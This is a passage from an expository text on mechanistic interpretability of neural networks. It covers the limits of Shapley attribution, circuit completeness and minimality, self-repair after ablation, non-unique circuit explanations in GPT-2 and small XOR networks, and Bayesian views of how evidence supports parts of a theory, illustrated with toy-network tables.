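A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each. The proof takes any behaviour near the input being explained and any target score, then changes the model far from that input until the method returns that score. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a small change and still receive the same score.

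Kumar and colleagues give the example of the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and varies by about 1. At x = 1, the Shapley value of x is 2. The output is already at its maximum there, so raising x further would lower it, although a reader might take the positive Shapley value to mean the opposite.

The worst case might not be typical of real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They checked how well attribution methods predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, did much better on some tabular datasets but not on images.

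The theorem does not directly cover components that are only on or off, since it assumes inputs that can vary continuously or take many values. The underlying problem remains, though. Consider a second network in which A, B, C and D simply add 2, 2, 8 and 3 to the score. It has the same Shapley values as the toy network, but its components behave differently when we remove them:

| Removed | Loss in the toy network | Loss in the additive network |
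|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 8 |

The Shapley value is useful for dividing a total effect among components, but the shares alone don't determine what an ablation would do. To make predictions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model directly as many times as the task requires. In one of their examples, a test for a watermark's influence through ten pixels needs about 20,000 evaluations to be over 90% sensitive without false alarms. For a component, the equivalent is to run the ablation.

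### Too many subsets

Even a researcher who accepts the axioms can rarely compute the exact values. Four components have 16 subsets, ten have 1,024, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

The usual approach is to sample random orders, switch the components on in each order, and average what each component adds. In the toy network, A adds 12 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its estimated share after 2,000 orders would typically be off by about 0.1. The error depends on how much a component's contribution varies and how many orders are drawn, not directly on the number of subsets. Each order still requires one run of the model per component.

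In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used sampling to find the filters with the highest Shapley values in image classifiers, with an algorithm orders of magnitude faster than earlier approximations. Removing the top 30 filters practically destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a large image classifier. This is good evidence that the sampled values identify important filters, though it does not test whether credit is divided correctly among those 30.

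Exact values are also feasible for small groups. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) divide the credit for a single attention head among its query, its keys and the content it moves. They run the head with all eight combinations of normal and altered versions of the three, and score its output by how well it aligns with the direction that separates the two answers. On IOI, most of the name movers' score came from their queries, which agrees with the finding by Wang and colleagues that S-inhibition heads act through those queries. Most of the S-inhibition heads' score came from their keys. Unpack, by contrast, assigns a third of the credit to each of the three parts in advance.

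For larger circuits, we can divide the credit among groups of components first and then among the members of each group. Treating the seven classes of IOI heads as seven players would reduce the number of subsets from 67 million to 128. Grouping also helps with near-duplicates, because their order of importance may be arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a model's inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties at once. For example, across 20 retrained models, Shapley-based scores can put income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. Giving the two inputs a joint share would avoid ranking them arbitrarily.

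Grouping changes the shares as well as the amount of computation needed. If we treat A and B in the toy network as one group, the group gets 6, C gets 6 and D gets 3. Dividing the group's share equally then gives A and B 3 each, instead of the 2 each got as separate players. This removes the penalty for being duplicates, but we had to know that A and B were duplicates to choose the group. An investigator who had found only A would have had no reason to group it with anything.

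## Redundant components and compensation after removal

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy the right name to the output. They repeated their path patching in the ablated model and found other heads writing the name instead. The eight with the largest direct influence are the *backup name movers* of the IOI circuit. In the intact model, only four of these closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two copy the subject, which is the wrong answer.

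A circuit can be faithful even if it leaves out the backup name movers, because they add little while the name movers are active. Wang and colleagues therefore used two further criteria that also involve removing parts of the circuit.

### Completeness and minimality

To test *completeness*, we remove the same set K of circuit components from the circuit and from the full model. The incompleteness score is the gap between the two results:

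incompleteness(K) = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

A complete circuit has a low score for every K. In the toy network, we can test the circuit of A and C with all four possible sets:

| Removed from both (K) | Circuit of A and C | Full network | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and C | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Removing A reveals that the circuit lacks B, because B keeps the full network at 15 while the circuit falls to 0. If we add B to the circuit, the score is 3 for every K, because only D's contribution is still missing.

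*Minimality* checks that a circuit has no unnecessary members. For each component v, there should be a set K of other circuit components for which

|F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K)|

is large. In the circuit of A, B and C, removing A changes nothing while B is on, but it costs 12 points once B is off, so A passes. The criterion is lenient, since one such set is enough, however unusual the state it puts the network in.

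The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested ten random sets, each whole class of heads, and sets built by a greedy search that chose heads one at a time to maximize incompleteness. The random sets and whole classes had low incompleteness scores, but the greedy sets scored as high as 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues usually could not interpret them.

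Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit beat their simpler 13-head circuit on the random sets and the classes, but the two did about equally badly under the greedy search. The 26-head circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion. It passed the minimality test, because each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair

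Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues saw later layers offset an ablation in a model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the layer's output with reference values from 15 other prompts. They then compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. Ablating an attention layer could cause a later attention layer to raise the logit of the model's top answer more than before, which they named the *Hydra effect*. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

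In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit accounted for 92% of the variance. Nearly all the compensation at that layer came from MLP blocks lowering the answer's logit less, so little of it came from another layer taking over the ablated layer's function.

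Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured compensation, or *self-repair*, by

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

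Researchers found self-repair of late heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model gave the correct word a higher logit after a head was ablated than before.

Part of the compensation comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor, which makes everything that remains larger. If the correct word has a logit of 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3, which offsets more than half of a lost direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference,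 since a 2% increase in the IOI task's difference of 3.56 adds only 0.07.

Another part of the compensation comes from a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head's effect. In Llama-7B, the final MLP block has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the words tested, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the words tested.

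Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. They also suggested, more speculatively, that successive layers each improve a prediction of the next word, so that a later head does a task if an earlier one has not done it. In support of this, the backup name movers start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to be repaired, so the idea cannot cover every kind of head.

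### Standbys and counterweights

The same amount of self-repair can come from two different arrangements. In both of the following small networks, a component P adds 10 to the score. The first also has a *counterweight*, which subtracts 7 when P is on and nothing when P is off. The second has a *standby*, which adds nothing when P is on and 7 when P is off.

| Second component | Nothing removed | P removed | Second component removed | Both removed |
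|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Standby | 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

Removing P lowers the score by 3 points in each network although its direct effect is 10, so the self-repair is 7 in each. We can tell the networks apart by removing the second component alone, which raises the score by 7 in the first and changes nothing in the second. The counterweight in the first network never helps to produce the behaviour, but it lowers the score less once P is removed.

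In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation they measured is of the counterweight kind. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge factual statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and they kept the pairs that each model judged correctly, which numbered 478 to 598 per model. The score was the average logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one, with each average taken over spellings such as "True" and "true".

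In each model they identified a *core* of one or two MLP neurons. Setting the core to its value on the partner statement lowered the total score by 52.7% in Llama, 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral. They describe these figures as the share of the verdict that the core carries. But the intervention reverses the core's signal rather than just removing it. If the score falls evenly as the signal goes from normal to reversed, removing the signal would lower the score by only half as much, or about 26% to 28%. Even with the signal reversed, all four models still favoured the right verdict on average.

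### Ablation as a dose

To study the steps between a normal and a reversed signal, Ahmad and colleagues put every ablation of a core neuron on one scale. If the neuron's output is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The *dose* λ is the amount of the neuron's true-or-false signal that remains. At λ = 1 the neuron's output is normal, at 0 it is halfway between its values on the two statements and carries no signal, and at −1 it is its value on the partner statement.

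Suppose the outputs are 7 and 3, so the halfway value is 5. Mean ablation with an overall average of 4.5 gives a dose of −0.25, which is close to removing the signal. Zero ablation gives −2.5, which goes far beyond reversing it. The dose from mean ablation can also vary greatly between pairs. With outputs of 5.2 and 4.8, it is −2.5 because the two outputs are so close together.

Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives no steadier results, because the replacement either roughly preserves the signal or roughly reverses it. This might explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on ordinary text.

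At each dose, they measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. They did this by replacing the component's output with its value on the partner statement, in a model whose core had received the same dose, and recording how far the score fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A component is called a *counterweight* if γ is negative and a *relay* if γ is positive.

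One neuron in Mistral contributes about −0.39 on its own and has a slope of about −0.40 with respect to the core's signal. It normally contributes −0.79, so it works against the right verdict. Removing the core's signal changes its contribution to −0.39. A researcher who saw only this rise of 0.40 might conclude that the neuron had started to compensate. According to the dose law, the neuron depended on the core all along, and the ablation only reduced the signal it was opposing.

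If a component switched on only after the core's signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used those lines to predict new results at 1/2 and −1/2. The predictions accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They tested 81 components downstream of the cores, mostly single neurons, and 68 of them (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero.

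They also tested the IOI circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of the ten follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, has the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest is −0.13. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. The response of head 11.10 was curved, but it became nearly straight when they added head 10.7 to the core, which suggests that the core affects head 11.10 mainly through head 10.7.

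### How far the dose law reaches

The abstract describes 68 of 81 components as following a straight line, but they were only shown to have a nonzero slope, so the figure is weaker evidence for the law than it first appears. Ahmad and colleagues did test for straightness on the IOI heads. They report that joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new doses with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and that a quadratic curve did better still. The curvature was small, so a line is a good approximation, but the data give no reason to prefer it to other smooth curves.

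The law also holds only up to full reversal, a dose of −1. Beyond that the contributions level off, and zero ablation often produces doses in this range. The main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and from components chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that depend very little on the core in the normal run and become active only after an ablation.

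The seven heads include only four of the IOI circuit's eight backup name movers: 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. Two more are the unresponsive heads 10.1 and 10.6, and the other two are in the same layer as the core, so they cannot respond to it. The experiment also left name mover 10.0 running, whereas Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. The experiment is good evidence that head 10.7 is a counterweight, but it does not fully explain why their ablation caused only a 5% drop.

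A negative slope also does not mean that a component works against the right answer. Another Mistral neuron in Ahmad and colleagues' results has an own contribution of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Under the dose law, the core cancels nearly all of this contribution in the normal run, leaving 0.002. When the core's signal is gone, the neuron contributes 0.095 toward the right answer. It therefore looks like a standby, although the paper's definition makes it a counterweight.

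### Overdetermination and pre-emption

McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output belongs to the component that acts in the intact model or to those that compensate after it is removed. Philosophers of causation have long studied similar cases and distinguish two kinds.

In *overdetermination*, several causes operate and each would have been enough on its own. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have started the fire. Neither made a difference given the other, but it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused the fire.

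In *pre-emption*, one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but we still think that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

In the toy network, A and B both compute the intermediate result, so the network is a case of overdetermination. If B ran only when A's output was missing, the network would be a case of pre-emption, but every score in its table would stay the same. Any measure calculated from those scores alone, including the Shapley value, therefore gives the same result in both cases. We can tell the cases apart only by looking at what B computes while A is running.

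### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that distinguishes the two cases. Let k be the smallest number of other things we would have to change to make the outcome depend on a given cause. Then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Anything that is not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote was decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

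To apply this to the toy network, we need a yes-or-no outcome, such as a score of at least 12. Removing C lowers the score to 3, so C is decisive already and gets 1. A becomes decisive once we switch off B, which is one change, so A gets 1/2, and so does B. D gets 0 because its 3 points never move the score across the threshold. Other thresholds give other answers:

| Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
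| Score of at least 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score of at least 12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of at least 13 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are not shares of the score, since they add up to 2 in the second row. D's credit also goes from 0 to 1 when the threshold rises by one point, so a researcher who uses this measure on a logit difference has to justify the threshold.

In the story of the bottle, Suzy gets 1/2. Billy gets 0 because his throw was not a cause. His throw becomes decisive if we stop Suzy from throwing, but the definition of a cause also requires the result to hold when we fix events along the cause's own route as they actually happened. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so if we stop Suzy and keep that fact fixed, the bottle stays intact even though Billy throws. By the same reasoning, B gets 1/2 if it runs alongside A and 0 if it runs only in A's absence.

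This result depends on the causal model. If the model includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, Billy gets 1/2 too. Halpern accepts this and argues that people should then debate which model describes the world better. The question is easier to settle for a neural network, because we can record B's output in the normal run. For uncertain cases, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes averaging the degree over the possibilities. An investigator who thinks B is equally likely to be active or idle would give it 1/4.

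Another weakness is that the measure ignores how many ways a component can become decisive. In a three-player example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), the outcome would change if the third player and either of the others changed together. All three players get a score of 1/2, although the third belongs to both pairs. The paper uses a Shapley value to account for this, but the resulting values compare players only within one model, whereas the degree of responsibility is meant to be comparable across models.

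### What a standby component should get

Chockler reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility. This tells us about human judgement, not about which measure is useful for a network. For the two versions of B, the possible answers are:

| Component | Active in the normal run? | Points added when its substitute is off | Degree of responsibility for a score of at least 12 |
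|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 12 | 1/2 |
| B, running alongside A | Yes | 12 | 1/2 |
| B, running only without A | No | 12 | 0 |

To explain why the network gave a particular answer, we should credit each component for what it did in that run. A backup that did nothing gets no credit, and a component that worked against the answer gets negative credit, even if its contribution rises when another component is ablated. On the IOI task, the name movers should get the credit for moving the name, and a backup should get credit only for what it adds while the name movers are intact.

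For someone who wants to change the network, what a component would do after a removal matters more than what it does in the intact network. Removing A will not eliminate a behaviour if B can replace A, even if B was inactive beforehand. B is therefore as important as A for this purpose, and the right test is to remove them together. The completeness criterion can reveal that a substitute exists even when the explanation does not mention it.

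The degree of responsibility is most useful for judging how easily a behaviour could fail. C's degree of 1 means that losing C alone would push the score below 12, while A's degree of 1/2 means that one other component would have to fail before losing A had that effect. But the degree of 0 for an idle B is misleading for this purpose, because B lets the network survive the loss of A.

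## When different circuits explain the same behaviour

In the toy network, the circuit of A and C has a faithfulness of 80%, and so does the circuit of B and C. Neither circuit has an unnecessary member, but the component that computes the intermediate result differs between them. An explanation is *non-unique*, or *non-identifiable*, when incompatible explanations meet the same standard equally well.

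Researchers can end up with different explanations for three reasons:

- **Redundancy.** The network contains several sets of components that can each produce the behaviour, such as A with C and B with C.
- **Noise in the discovery method.** Errors in the estimated scores change which components make the cut. Better estimates would reduce this.
- **Freedom of mapping.** Researchers can agree on the components and still match them to different steps of an algorithm. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both of its inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count any output above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we count only outputs above 1.5, it computes AND.

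These causes can combine. A and B are interchangeable, so if a method keeps only two components, tiny errors in their scores will determine whether it keeps A or B.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They could interpret the neurons of each of these subnetworks as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activations.

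They also started from the algorithm, taking two ways of computing XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values of each. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The search for subnetworks did not require them to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in connections that don't contribute to the behaviour. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because each passed an intervention test.

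As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once, up to four, reduced the number. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations a language model's behaviour has.

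### Two circuits for the IOI task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by searching for small sets of edges that could do a task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

For the IOI task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the model's total. Both scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, or 4.1%, a proportion called the *Jaccard index*. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, or 1.9%, although Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance.

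Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are all active in the normal run, unlike the backup heads in the IOI circuit, which become important after an ablation, but their results don't establish this. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still there. The two IOI circuits are therefore not independent copies of a mechanism, even though each works in isolation. In the toy network, by contrast, B and C keep working when we remove A. Chen and colleagues' search also favoured circuits whose removal made the rest of the model fail.

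They then ran the search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which they take as evidence against a common core. However, 20 circuits each made of about 3% of the edges, chosen at random, would almost never share even one edge. A circuit of only the 11 shared edges also gave the right name more than 90% of the time, so the circuits do seem to share a small core.

Three of these edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 normally lowers the logit of the right name. A likely explanation is that the three edges supply the content the head moves but nothing to direct its attention. The head would then attend equally to every position and lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the three-edge circuit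 solves the task differently from the full model.

Chen and colleagues also report that cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that removing head 10.7 from the IOI circuit raises the logit difference, since two of the edges affect only that head. When they searched separately on sentences where the correct name comes first and sentences where it comes second, they found sparse, accurate circuits that used none of the three edges.

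A more demanding standard for success removes some of the alternative circuits. A circuit can score 100% by giving the right name a slightly higher logit than the wrong one on every sentence, even if its logits are otherwise unlike the model's. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a stricter standard with a different search method. When the method optimised only for the task, the two least similar IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest index was 34.0%.

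### Noise from the data and the method

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when the example inputs change. They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for scoring edges, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the original examples with replacement to make 100 datasets and extracted a circuit from each. The mean Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index would share about 72% of their edges.

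Part of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean when the effect was computed exactly, by ablation. It often exceeded the mean when the effect was estimated with a fast gradient method. Averaging over many inputs reduces both kinds of variation. For an edge whose effect varies by half its mean, an average over 100 inputs would typically be off by 5%. This error matters mainly for edges near the cut-off, but there may be many of them.

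Changing the settings of the method could have a larger effect than changing the data. On one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, a circuit found with one combination of settings had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit. Such circuits are not all equally good explanations, though. The IOI circuits in the same comparison gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Disagreement between circuits this inaccurate is evidence about the method, but very weak evidence about redundancy in the model.

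Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish instability, which we observe in a method's results, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They recommend reporting the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Better scoring can make circuit discovery more stable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed EAP-IG to weight each gradient by how much the component's output changes at that step. Circuits found with their method from different samples of 1,000 inputs overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. Since the model was the same, at least some of the original instability came from the scoring.

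### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Wu and colleagues also found differences that better scoring did not remove. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, the circuits may explain different behaviours that researchers have treated as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging scores over a dataset assumes that every example involves the same mechanism.

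However, low overlap alone does not show that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from an earlier sequence. In each model, they extracted three circuits for each of four word-frequency bands and three for a mixed control set. The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare words were larger.

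They then tested the circuits on words from other bands. The edges found only for rare words helped with all bands, whereas edges in a special mechanism for rare words should help mainly with those words. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could have missed advantages of about one or two percentage points of accuracy.

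This result depends on testing only the edges in the circuit. Many evaluations also keep every other outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, and doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in these experiments. If two circuits both score well on such a test, much of their accuracy may come from edges that neither includes.

The same check would strengthen Wu and colleagues' claim. They describe one case where a circuit found for one sentence had the opposite of its intended effect on another, but a general claim about different mechanisms needs systematic tests of this kind.

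### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani asked whether the same components recur across examples of a task (*consistency*) and whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others (*specificity*). For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The table gives their results with EAP-IG.

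| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. IOI is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. In the one model tested, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

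The choice of method can also affect which components a circuit contains more than the choice of task does. Circuits of heads and blocks that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while those that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of 0.23.

Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs to locate the parts specific to a task, this time keeping only components that appeared in every example's circuit. For five of the six tasks, ablating the components shared by both circuits did the most damage. Ablating those found only in the task's circuit generally harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

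In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, which suggests its role has little to do with any particular task.

Suppose the toy network also does a second task, on which ablating C lowers the score by 12 points and ablating D doesn't change it. On the original task, ablating C still lowers the score by 12 points and ablating D lowers it by 3. If we subtract the drop on the second task from the drop on the original, C gets 0 and D gets 3. C has more causal credit for the original behaviour, but we learn more from D about what is distinctive in how the network produces it. A researcher who wants to remove this behaviour and leave the other intact should target D, even though removing D has only a small effect.

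C can still contribute to the original task even if the subtraction leaves it with no credit. The subtraction measures how specific C's effect is to that task, and the result depends on which other tasks we choose for comparison. It is best to report C's effects on the original task and on the other tasks separately, so that readers can see whether a large effect is specific.

### How often a component belongs to a circuit

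When several circuits are equally good, we can report how often each component appears in them. In the toy network, the two-component circuits with 80% faithfulness are A with C and B with C. A and B each appear in one of them, C appears in both, and D appears in neither.

If some circuits are more probable than others, we can weight them accordingly. *Bayesian model averaging* gives each component the total probability of the circuits that contain it:

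P(i is in the circuit | data) = Σ P(S | data), summed over every circuit S that contains i

A component's *inclusion probability* is the total probability of the circuits that contain it. If the data gave the circuit of A and C a probability of 0.7 and the circuit of B and C a probability of 0.3, the inclusion probabilities would be 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1 for C. Statisticians use this approach to infer causal graphs from data. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) summarises the possible graphs by the inclusion probability of each edge. *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (2025) estimates that probability by sampling many graphs in proportion to their probability and calculating the fraction that contain the edge.

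Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest treating the circuits found from resampled data as a first approximation to such a distribution. But the frequency with which a component appears in these circuits measures only how reliably the method selects it. A biased method could select the wrong component every time, giving it a frequency of 1.

The result also depends on which circuits we allow. The circuit of A, B and C has a faithfulness of 80% too. If we include it and give all three circuits equal weight, A and B rise to 2/3 each. A rule against unnecessary members would exclude this circuit, while requiring completeness would favour it.

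One objection to averaging is that it can describe a mechanism that no single circuit has. A diagram with A and B drawn at half strength and C at full strength matches neither original circuit. The problem is worse if we turn the probabilities back into a circuit. A common rule, the *median probability model*, keeps every part with an inclusion probability above 0.5. Here it keeps only C, which scores 0 by itself.

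An inclusion probability of 1/2 means that it is uncertain whether A belongs to the circuit, not that A gets half of the effect. The probabilities add up to 2 in this example because each circuit has two members, and they would still add up to 2 if the score were 1,500. D has an inclusion probability of 0, even though it adds 3 points.

This reply works well when the uncertainty comes from noise, because better data should move the probability towards 0 or 1. With true redundancy, A would still appear in only half of the equally good circuits even if we knew everything about the network. The probability of one half then reflects the fact that A is replaceable, so calling it uncertainty is misleading.

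It helps to report the probabilities of whole circuits as well. If A and B were included independently, each with probability 1/2, they would appear together a quarter of the time. But each of the two original circuits contains exactly one of them, which suggests that they are substitutes.

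## How a successful prediction supports the parts of a theory

Inclusion probabilities concern which components belong in a circuit, but an explanation also makes claims about what those components do. A successful test usually involves several of these claims at once, so it is unclear how much the result supports each one. Philosophers of science face the same problem with theories of every kind. They call the support that evidence gives to a claim *confirmation*.

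### Why claims meet the evidence in groups

Newton's law of gravitation relates forces, masses and distances, but an astronomer at a telescope sees only spots of light. To predict where a spot will appear, she also needs claims about the planets' masses and positions, how light travels and how the telescope works. These claims are *auxiliary assumptions*, which she needs to derive the prediction but is not testing.

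In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that most important claims in physics imply nothing observable without additional assumptions. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all our beliefs, including logic and mathematics. *Confirmation holism* is the view that evidence bears only on whole bodies of claims.

Duhem was right that we need several claims to derive a prediction. But a successful prediction may still support some of them more than others, and we may be able to say how much it supports each one.

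But logic alone won't tell us how to divide the support. On the simplest *hypothetico-deductive* account, evidence confirms a claim if the claim and some auxiliaries together entail the evidence and the auxiliaries alone do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) explains why this condition is too easy to meet. For example, if we add the auxiliary "if Venus has a moon, it rained in Paris today", then observing that it rained in Paris today confirms the claim that Venus has a moon. We can construct such an auxiliary for any claim and any observation compatible with it, and it doesn't matter on this account how believable the auxiliary is.

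### A posterior for each part

In Bayesian accounts of confirmation, a claim's *prior* is how probable we consider it before seeing the evidence, and its *posterior* is how probable we consider it afterwards. To divide support between the two parts of a theory, we also need the *likelihood* of the evidence, which is its probability under each combination of true and false parts.

Suppose two independent claims, H1 and H2, have priors of 0.6 and 0.5. The evidence E has a probability of 0.9 if both are true, 0.5 if only H1 is true, and 0.1 otherwise.

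| True claims | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| H1 only | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| H2 only | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

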